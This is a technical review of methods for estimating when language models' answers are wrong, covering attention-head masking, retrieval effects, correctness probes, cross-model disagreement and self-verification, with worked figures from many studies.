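CCPS takes little compute because it recomputes only the final step from hidden state to logits. The classifier for multiple-choice questions has just 9,542 parameters. But each model needs its own classifier, and training each multiple-choice classifier took 18,650 labelled answers. Head masking needs labels only to choose a layer and a threshold.

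### Why disagreement is not the same as ignorance

Researchers often call this kind of disagreement *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge that more training data could reduce. They call the average entropy of the separate predictions *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that would remain however much the model learned. For example, "Name a city in the UK" has many right answers, so even a perfect model could not predict which one comes next.

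This interpretation depends on whether the different versions of the model are all plausible results of training on the same data. If they were, their disagreement would show what the data did not determine. But head masking creates the versions by disabling randomly chosen heads, at a rate the researchers set. Raising that rate from 15% to 30% would usually increase the disagreement, even though the information the model learned in training would be the same. The same is true of the noise in TokUR.

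A model can also lack the right answer without showing any disagreement. Disagreement is zero if the model spreads its probability for someone's birthday evenly over all 365 dates under every mask, or if it has learned a popular misconception so thoroughly that every mask gives the same wrong answer. Conversely, disagreement is high when a model picks up the right answer from the passage but carries it through only a few heads.

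The formula also faces a mathematical objection, because it gives a higher score to firm conflict between masks than to a general lack of information. With two possible answers, the score reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half the masks are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other. If the masks' probabilities are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is only 0.193, even though this pattern looks more like complete ignorance because it favours no probability over any other. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wimmer and colleagues that raises formal objections to this way of dividing uncertainty, and they claim only to measure disagreement.

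The TokUR results also suggest that the two labels don't describe what the quantities measure in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on three sets of mathematics problems, and the "aleatoric" part had a higher AUROC for identifying wrong solutions than the "epistemic" part in 11 of the 12 combinations, though sometimes only by a small margin. The "epistemic" part might be expected to do better, because each problem has one right answer.

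## Filtering answers taken from a passage and answers taken from memory

Kim and colleagues predicted that head masking would work best on grounded questions, where the answer is in the prompt, and would add little when a model answers from memory. They reasoned that the two kinds of answer seem to depend on different parts of the model.

In these models, only attention moves information between positions in the text, so an answer copied from the passage must pass through attention heads. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which a small set of heads does most of this copying, and others in which changing a single head can switch the model's answer between the one in the passage and one it has memorized.

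Recalled facts are probably stored mostly in the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. Attention heads extract a stored fact and move it to where the model needs it, whether the fact is stored strongly or weakly, so disturbing them may show little about whether the fact is right. This would explain how answers on TriviaQA can be fragile even though their fragility is only weakly related to error.

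### Confident but fragile answers on bAbI

Kim and colleagues split 1,000 bAbI answers from Qwen3-4B at the median sequence probability and at the median fragility score (Sem-ASMI). Among those with above-median probability, 31% of the fragile answers were wrong, compared with 10% of the robust ones.

They then tested a two-step filter that keeps the half of the answers with the highest sequence probability, then drops the more fragile half of those. For comparison, they tried dropping the half with the higher entropy instead.

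| | Answers kept | Right | Wrong | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident half | 500 | 420 | 80 | 16.0% |
| After dropping the more fragile half | 250 | 236 | 14 | 5.6% |
| After dropping the half with higher entropy | 250 | 227 | 23 | 9.2% |

The fragility step discards 66 wrong answers and 184 right ones. If a right answer gains 1 point, the step raises the total score only when a wrong answer loses more than 184/66, or about 2.8 points. The entropy step discards 57 wrong answers and 193 right ones, so its break-even penalty is about 3.4 points.

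The simplest way to drop another 250 answers would be to raise the threshold on sequence probability, which needs no masking. The published comparison uses entropy instead, so it doesn't show how much better the fragility step is than a stricter version of the original filter.

The error rates of 31% and 10% don't average to 16% because the two groups differ in size. Kim and colleagues took the median fragility over all 1,000 answers, and most confident answers are more robust than that. If $x$ of the 500 confident answers are fragile, then

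$$0.31x + 0.10(500 - x) = 80$$

which gives $x \approx 143$. There are therefore about 143 fragile answers with 44 errors and 357 robust ones with 36 errors.

The two-step filter drops all 143 fragile answers and the 107 most fragile "robust" ones, 250 in total. About 22 of those 107 must be errors, or one in five, compared with 14 of the 250 answers that remain, or about one in eighteen. The score therefore also ranks answers within the robust group, and the median is not a natural boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

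### The same filter on CoQA and TriviaQA

CoQA supplies a passage, while TriviaQA tests memory. The table shows the share of wrong answers at each stage, again for Qwen3-4B.

| Dataset | Confident half | After the fragility step | After the entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

On TriviaQA, dropping fragile answers cuts the error rate by more than half, a larger relative cut than on CoQA. But dropping answers by entropy does slightly better, and entropy comes from the original pass through the model, so an operator would gain nothing from the forty extra passes needed to measure fragility.

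On the two grounded datasets, fragility beat entropy no matter how many of the confident answers the filter dropped. But on CoQA and bAbI alike, the two filters differ by only nine errors in 250 answers, so another sample of questions could give a noticeably different margin.

The scores follow the same pattern when each is used alone over the whole range of coverage. Fragility had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve than entropy on bAbI (0.133 versus 0.151) and CoQA (0.123 versus 0.134), but a higher one on TriviaQA (0.327 versus 0.305).

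### Does fragility add anything to confidence?

Fragile answers tend to be less confident, so fragility might predict errors only because it tracks confidence. To test this, Kim and colleagues predicted each answer's fragility score from its sequence probability and entropy, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The difference, or residual, is the part of the score that probability and entropy don't account for. The researchers fitted the prediction on some answers and computed the residuals on others, so that no answer's own score was used to predict it.

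The table gives the residual's AUROC for detecting errors.

| Model | bAbI | CoQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.589 | 0.549 | 0.550 or 0.501 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.603 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.511 |

Kim and colleagues count five of the six grounded results as better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60. The exception is CoQA with the 8-billion-parameter model. One of the five, SQuAD with the smaller model, is doubtful because its AUROC was 0.550 with one random set of masks and 0.501 with another. On TriviaQA, neither model's result differs from chance.

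The fragility score adds a small amount of new information. Combining it with sequence probability and entropy raised the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.020. Some of the residual may also still reflect confidence, since this kind of regression removes only linear relationships. The TriviaQA results count against that explanation, because any remaining confidence signal should have predicted errors there too.

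On TriviaQA, the difference in error rate between confident, fragile answers and confident, robust ones disappears entirely once sequence probability and entropy are taken into account, because even within the confident half, the fragile answers were less confident. Without this test, the second method would seem to work best on TriviaQA, where the fragile answers' error rate was 28 percentage points higher, compared with 21 points on bAbI and 12 on CoQA.

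Fragility also does not detect a class of errors that entropy cannot. When both scores flagged the same number of bAbI answers, each caught some errors that the other missed, in roughly equal numbers.

Kim and colleagues also measured, for each token, how concentrated the prediction's dependence was in a few heads, and correlated this with the disagreement between masks. The correlation was 0.09 on CoQA, 0.14 on SQuAD and 0.14 on bAbI, but −0.10 on TriviaQA. Greater uncertainty therefore went with reliance on fewer heads in the grounded tasks and on more heads in the memory task. The signs of the correlations fit the theory, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

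### Removing the passage

TriviaQA and the grounded datasets differ in topic, difficulty and other ways besides the source of the answer. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the same 5,000 SQuAD questions through Qwen3-4B with and without the passage, and compared the prediction rejection ratios of fragility and sequence probability.

| Condition | Fragility minus sequence probability | 95% interval |
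|---|---|---|
| With the passage | −0.034 | −0.078 to +0.010 |
| Without the passage | −0.054 | −0.088 to −0.021 |

They interpret this as a tie that becomes a clear deficit when the model has to answer from memory. But the gap changed by only 0.020 and the two intervals overlap heavily, so the experiment is weak evidence that removing the passage made fragility less useful. Fragility also had no advantage on this dataset even when the model had the passage.

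The questions also became far harder without the passage. The average quality score of the answers fell from 0.867 to 0.109, which means nearly all of them were wrong. That left few right answers for any confidence score to rank highly.

With 256 tokens kept per masked pass instead of 64, fragility was still 0.041 below sequence probability on TriviaQA. The 64-token limit therefore doesn't explain the poor results there.

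### Where the gain disappears

Kim and colleagues ran the two-step filter on only one model, the base version of Qwen3-4B. The next table shows how much higher or lower the prediction rejection ratio was for fragility than for sequence probability, and suggests that this model was a favourable choice.

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | bAbI | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.18 | −0.06 |
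| Qwen3-8B | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.01 | +0.51 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.01 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.00 |

On CoQA and bAbI, the other three models gained at most 0.02. Kim and colleagues chose bAbI for close analysis because it had the largest gap between the two scores, so the fall from 16.0% to 5.6% comes from their most favorable case.

The large gains on SQuAD probably come from averaging over tokens, which removes the length bias of sequence probability. Perplexity also averages over tokens and did about as well as fragility (0.73 against 0.69 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.81 against 0.83 for Mistral-7B).

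With Qwen3-4B on SQuAD, the fragility step did not reduce errors among the confident answers, probably because averaging over SQuAD's long answers hides single fragile words. In one set of masks, using the most fragile token in each answer instead of the average raised the residual AUROC from 0.550 to 0.613. The researchers did not test whether this change would make the filter reduce errors.

Disagreement failed to separate Llama-2-7B's right and wrong answers on bAbI for a different reason: masking heads barely changed the model's predictions. The average disagreement was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers, compared with 0.017 for right answers and 0.045 for wrong ones in Qwen3-8B. Sequence probability still separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75. Kim and colleagues suggest that an operator could spot this kind of failure without labelled answers by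 checking whether disagreement is close to zero throughout. They base this suggestion on one case, which they examined after seeing the result.

Adding fragility also did not improve a selector fitted to all the answers at once. Kim and colleagues trained one logistic model on sequence probability and entropy, and another on those two plus fragility. At coverages of 70%, 80% and 90%, the two models had about the same retained error, both on the grounded datasets and on TriviaQA.

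Their explanation is that fragility is informative mainly among confident answers, whereas a single fitted model gives it the same weight for every answer. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in coverage, since the two-step filter lets through answers to only 25% of the questions. The evidence so far shows no benefit from measuring fragility in a system that has to answer most of its questions.

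### When the passage is false

All these grounded tests used passages that contain the right answer. If a passage is false, a model can interpret it correctly and still give a wrong answer.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested this with 3,000 questions from two public datasets and three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages to include plausible falsehoods. Each model then answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the true passage and 15 times with the false one.

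The researchers picked out the questions that a model mostly got right on its own and mostly got wrong after reading the false passage. On these questions, the uncertainty score stayed low or fell in all three models, most clearly in Gemma 3 12B. A useful score would have risen, since the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

Zhou and colleagues show this result as plotted distributions and give no size for the effect. Their uncertainty score also differs from the ones a confidence filter normally uses. It takes the $K$ largest logits, $a_1$ to $a_K$, and computes

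$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

With two logits of 30 and 25, the score is 2/57, or 0.035. If both logits were 100 higher, the score would drop to 0.008, but the softmax probabilities would be the same. A fall in this score therefore doesn't prove that the answer's probability rose.

In their main example, the probability of the answer's first token did rise. When asked who the US president was, Qwen2.5-7B began its answer with "Joe", whose logit was 4.75 above that of the next most likely token. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it began with "Ol", whose lead was 13.24. Going by the logits shown, the probability rose from about 0.98 to almost exactly 1, so any confidence filter would have kept the false answer.

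The model is arguably working as intended in such cases, because grounded question answering means answering from the passage. Its confidence then reflects how clearly the passage supports the answer. Head masking would probably not help either, because a plainly worded false statement can reach the answer through as many heads as a true one, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### When documents conflict

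*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used real web pages instead of rewritten ones. It contains 81 yes/no health questions with scientifically supported answers, and 920 pairs of pages that give opposite answers. The table shows the percentage of right answers for three of the models tested. Meditron3-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with further medical training.

| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
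|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of the cases, so always answering "no" would do nearly as well as Llama did without a page. Llama also did worse with a correct page than with none, perhaps because the pages averaged more than 2,300 words. Given the same two pages, GPT-4o scored 13 percentage points lower when the incorrect one came first.

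The prompts instructed the models to answer from the supplied pages, so a model that repeated an incorrect page was following its instructions. Meditron's better result came partly from not following them.

The difference in the models' probabilities matters more for a filter. Llama's probabilities were close to 1 whichever page it read. Meditron's tended to rise with a correct page, fall with an incorrect one and spread out when the pages disagreed. A fixed threshold would therefore withhold more of Meditron's answers when the page was wrong, but hardly any of Llama's. Zhang and colleagues don't report these probabilities separately for right and wrong answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

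When asked whether cell phones cause cancer, Llama correctly answered "no" with a probability of 0.72 with no page and 0.57 with a correct page. With an incorrect page, it answered "yes" with a probability of 0.87. A threshold of 0.8 would have discarded both correct answers and returned the wrong one. Meditron answered "no" all three times, with probabilities of 0.74 with no page, 0.96 with the correct page and 0.59 with the incorrect page, so the same threshold would have returned only the answer it gave with the correct page.

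### Any passage can raise confidence

Even an irrelevant passage can make a model look more certain. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages and adds them to the prompt. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of factual questions. These are the average semantic entropies on one of the sets, PopQA:

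| Model | No passage | Irrelevant passage | Relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |

For Mistral, the drop from an irrelevant passage was about 80% as large as the drop from a relevant one. An operator who set a threshold using questions without passages would therefore let more answers through after adding a search system, even if the search found nothing useful.

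The drop in semantic entropy seems to come from questions where the passage changed the answer. When Llama gave the same answer with and without an irrelevant passage, its semantic entropy on PopQA rose from 3.90 to 4.32. The average over all questions still fell, so entropy must have fallen on the questions where the answer changed. This suggests that the passage led the model to a new answer, which it then gave more consistently.

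Soudani and colleagues also looked at cases where uncertainty should rise. When Llama answered correctly on its own but wrongly after reading passages from a keyword search, semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55. When it gave the same wrong answer both times, entropy fell from 4.16 to 3.55. The researchers assumed here that any wrong answer contradicted the passage, but a search can return a passage that is irrelevant or false. They found similar results when a separate model checked whether the passage contradicted the answer.

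They corrected the scores by checking the answer against the passage. A small fact-checking model rates how well the passage supports the answer given with it ($R_2$) and the answer given without it ($R_1$), and another model rates how similar the two answers are ($E$). All three ratings run from 0 to 1, and the corrected uncertainty is

$$U' = (1.20 - 0.05E - 0.05R_1 - 0.90R_2)\,U$$

If the passage fully supports an answer that stayed the same, the formula multiplies its uncertainty by 0.20. If the answer changed and the passage supports neither version, the formula multiplies it by 1.20. Nearly all of the correction comes from $R_2$. For Llama with semantic entropy, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA.

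This correction assumes that the passage is true, so it would reduce the uncertainty of a wrong answer taken from one of the rewritten passages that Zhou and colleagues used. *NOVA* (2026) instead trains models to state better calibrated confidence when the retrieved passages are irrelevant or contradict one another.

### When the passage doesn't settle the question

A passage can be true and relevant but still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a passage sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a passage that places Ali in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a false passage can be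 sufficient.

This makes it possible to judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

Adding passages made the leading models of 2024 abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Passages also improved accuracy, so many of the extra answers were right, but when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

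Discarding every answer given with an insufficient passage would be too strict, because 35–62% of those answers were right, depending on the model and dataset. Sometimes the model could answer from memory, sometimes the passage supplied information missing from its memory, and sometimes the model guessed correctly between two options.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence rating in a simple logistic model that predicts errors. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, this raised accuracy among the retained answers by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when about 70% of answers were kept. On Musique, a harder set on which Gemma was right 18.4% of the time, the sufficiency label's weight in the fitted model was zero.

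### Missing clinical information

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a medical question lacks something that the answer depends on. The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They asked each model for an answer and a stated confidence, and counted a wrong answer as unsafe if its confidence was high, using 0.8 as the threshold.

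| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong, lower confidence | Wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 62.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 19.0% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 0.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained least often of the three models, but a filter on its stated confidence would have caught about three quarters of its wrong answers. The same filter would have caught less than a third of GPT-4o's wrong answers and almost none of Mistral's. How often a model abstains therefore poorly predicts how well a filter will work on it. Token probability might have worked better for Mistral, since its token probability averaged 0.66 while its stated confidence averaged 0.998.

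The test is somewhat artificial. It kept all the patient's details and left out only the right option, so a model might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also left the questions intact and added warnings that some clinical details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed, which they see as a failure to recognize uncertainty. But no details were missing, and accuracy hardly changed either, so the models had little reason to become less confident.

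Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the patient's case description from 100 US medical licensing questions, leaving the final question and the options, and added an option for "not enough information". Claude Opus 4.8 still chose a medical answer 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 17%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 15% and Grok 4.3 10%.

The prompt noted that one option might indicate missing information, which probably made abstaining easier than in ordinary use. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that offering such an option encouraged safe abstention far more than altering the question did, and that larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little.

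Some of the answers Afrasyab counted as failures may have been reasonable. On another exam dataset, the models gave a medical answer to 86–92% of questions after he removed the context, but those questions were short and often still answerable without it.

Afrasyab also tested free-text replies by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. The share of replies that answered confidently and ignored the gap, as judged by models from other companies, ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The true rates may be higher, because on a sample of 50 replies the model judges accepted 66–84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. He did not record token probabilities, so it is unclear how many of these replies a confidence filter would have stopped.

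## Adding a second check and setting the threshold

A second check examines the answers that a confidence filter would return and rejects some of them. It helps only if it can separate right answers from wrong ones when confidence is already high. The fragility score did this on some grounded questions but not on TriviaQA. Other checks use labelled answers, a second model or a further exchange with the same model. The operator has to choose a threshold for any of these checks.

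### Correctness probes and the zero-entropy cluster

When all ten samples agree, an answer's semantic entropy is zero, so a threshold must keep or discard all such answers together. In March 2026, Phillips and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA and found many of these answers, some right and some wrong.

A **correctness probe** trained on about 700 graded questions gave these tied answers a range of scores, and the wrong ones often had higher risk scores. The probe reads the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, rather than as the model finishes an answer, as Tan and colleagues' probes do. A system can therefore abstain without generating anything. However, the probe's score is the same whatever answer follows, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to get a question right.

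The best detector varied by model. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA. The last column combines the two scores in a small logistic model.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

For Llama and Ministral, the combination did worse than entropy alone. Averaged over the four models, it raised the AUROC from 0.826 to 0.839 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The combination may have done worse because the researchers fitted it on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the logistic model may have given it too much weight. Many of the differences may also be due to chance, since they are small and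 the test sets have only about 150 questions.

The probe made a much bigger difference when the other score was the average token log-probability, which needs no sampling. Adding the probe raised the average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.646 to 0.806, and the probe alone reached 0.801. An operator who has labelled answers but cannot generate ten samples per question therefore has the most to gain from a probe.

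### The error floor

Tied answers limit how low the retained error can go. Suppose 400 answers have zero entropy and 80 of them are wrong. The strictest threshold that returns any answers keeps all 400, so the retained error is 20%. A looser threshold would normally raise the error, because answers with higher entropy are wrong more often.

Phillips and colleagues saw such a floor with Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where the model got about half the questions wrong. No entropy-based score brought the error rate among retained answers down to 15% unless the filter discarded nearly all of the answers. Scores that included the probe had a lower floor.

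An operator who asks for an error rate below the floor will get a higher one. **Target calibration error** measures this gap. For each target $\alpha$ from 5% to 30%, the researchers chose the loosest threshold that met the target on about 150 calibration questions. They then measured the retained error $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ on new questions and averaged the differences:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\bigl[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha|\,\bigr]$$

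If targets of 5, 10 and 15% lead to actual error rates of 12, 13 and 15%, the gaps are 7, 3 and 0 percentage points, which average to a target calibration error of about 0.033. The measure penalizes error rates above and below the target equally, although only those above it are dangerous.

For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe to token log-probability lowered the target calibration error from 0.187 to 0.070, but adding it to semantic entropy lowered the error only from 0.071 to 0.061. For Qwen on the same dataset, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the error from 0.197 to 0.389. A probe may lower the floor for one model and make thresholds less reliable for another.

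MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical exam questions, was the clearest case where combining scores did not help. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the average target calibration error from 0.411 to 0.494. The models answered only 17–23% of the questions correctly, and Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is seldom right. At 23% accuracy, 700 training questions give the probe only about 160 right answers to learn from.

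### A second model that reads the answer

A probe on one model can miss errors that leave no trace in that model's internal activity. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier. They trained another probe on the verifier's internal activity and took a weighted average of the two error scores:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

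The weight $\lambda$ was chosen using labelled validation answers. The check takes only one pass through the verifier, but it requires access to the internals of both models.

They tested the method on self-consistent errors, which resampling cannot reveal. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a 14-billion-parameter verifier raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.840. That was the smallest gain among eight model-dataset combinations; the largest was 0.082. When they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the gains were 0.05 to 0.10.

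With Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 0.879. The verifier's probe reached 0.874 by itself, so the first model's internal activity added almost nothing. An operator who can run a 70-billion-parameter model on every question could also let it write the answers, which Tan and colleagues did not test.

The small verifiers give better evidence that two models can miss different errors. Alone, two 3-billion-parameter verifiers each had an AUROC of about 0.813, slightly below the original probe. Combining the original probe with the small Qwen verifier raised the AUROC to 0.836, and combining it with the small Llama verifier raised it to 0.845. Both verifiers were weaker than the model they checked, and the Llama verifier, which came from a different model family, helped more.

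### Disagreement between models

A second model can also help when only the text of its answers is available. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared a model's answers with one another and with those of other models. Let $s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity in meaning between two of the model's own answers, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. Their total uncertainty is

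$$\underbrace{(1 - s_{\text{self}})}_{\text{disagreement with itself}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{extra disagreement with others}} = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

The model's agreement with itself cancels out, so the total is how much its answers differ from those of the other models. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to it, the total is 0.7. If the other models always give that answer too, the total is zero.

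The main tests covered ten tasks and five chat models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the team tried more complex approaches, but that choosing models from different companies worked best.

Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did, so the method can catch some of the errors that resampling misses. With ten samples per question for both scores, the AUROC of total uncertainty was 0.15 higher than that of self-agreement on HotpotQA and 0.14 higher on CoQA. In a separate test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

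How much total uncertainty helps a filter depends on how strict the filter is. On TriviaQA, both scores gave 64.0% accuracy at 90% coverage, and at 80% coverage total uncertainty gave only a small improvement, from 69.0% to 70.2%. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.254 to 0.208, so most of the improvement must come at stricter thresholds. On TruthfulQA, total uncertainty reduced accuracy at 80% coverage from 75.0% to 73.0%. Disagreement is also a poor sign of error when a task has many good answers, as summarization does.

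### When models share mistakes

A second model cannot expose an error that it also makes. Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap between the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B and those of Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that shared errors are rare, but other studies found far more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of benchmark results and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

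These figures can all be correct because they have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly. The higher figures count only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model also gets 20% of the first model's missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to half of those, it repeats 10% of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions also allow fewer wrong answers than free text does.

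How much a second model improves a confidence filter depends mainly on how many of the first model's confident errors it repeats. Suppose 1,000 answers pass the filter, 50 of them wrong, and we keep only the answers on which both models agree. If the second model agrees with 90% of the right answers, 855 of them remain. If it repeats 20% of the errors, 10 wrong answers also remain, and 1.2% of the kept answers are wrong. If it repeats 60%, 30 wrong answers remain, and the share rises to 3.4%.

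*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also shared more errors, so checking answers with a second model may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. In an exploratory test of only 46 GPQA-Diamond questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

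Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong option often got the most votes.

### Asking the same model to check itself

Self-verification needs no second model. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested one form, the P(True) score, on multiple-choice questions.

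He compared it with two scores from the first pass, both based on the probability of each option's full text. One is the average log-probability per token, and the other is the total. The table gives AUROCs on ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions).

| Model | ARC, averaged | ARC, self-check | ARC, summed | TruthfulQA, averaged | TruthfulQA, self-check | TruthfulQA, summed |
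|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

The jump from 0.555 to 0.886 for Qwen2.5-7B is less impressive given that the summed score reached 0.753 without a second pass. The summed score sometimes picks a different option, so the two AUROCs don't cover exactly the same answers. Qwen2.5-7B got only 60% of the ARC questions right when it chose by average log-probability, so part of the gain may come from correcting a poor way of choosing answers.

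On TruthfulQA, the summed score beat self-verification for every model, by the widest margin at strict thresholds. With an error rate of at most 10%, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 12% of the TruthfulQA questions using the summed score and 0.3% using self-verification. Self-verification did better on ARC, where the model could answer 46% of the questions, compared with 33% using the summed score. Self-verification seems able to catch slips in reasoning, but if a model has learned a misconception, the same training will probably lead it to approve the wrong answer.

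There is little evidence that a model has special access to whether its own answers are right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained large models to predict success on MMLU questions without seeing the answers. Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right ones.

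Xiao and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on graded answers from eight models, roughly 10,000 from each. At a retained error of 5%, the judge allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a judge trained on a single model's answers. It worked well on models outside its training data but less well on new datasets.

### Making a model defend its answer

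A verifier can also question an answer before accepting it. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model, the prover, supports its answer with three to five separate claims. Another model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover replies and the exchange continues. The system returns the answer only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover has never changed its answer.

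With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system answered 77% of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. Drawing eight answers from Sonnet and returning one only when all eight agreed did better, with 72% coverage and 91.5% accuracy, but it took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the prover and verifier.

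The two methods worked better together. In a stricter version of the exchange, the verifier had to make at least one challenge before accepting an answer. Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times on 142 questions, and 12 of those answers were wrong. The exchange rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers and 27 right ones, which cut the error rate among the remaining answers from 8.5% to 3.7%. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 27/8, or about 3.4 points. Such a check can catch errors that every sample repeats, although 12 errors are too few to estimate how often.

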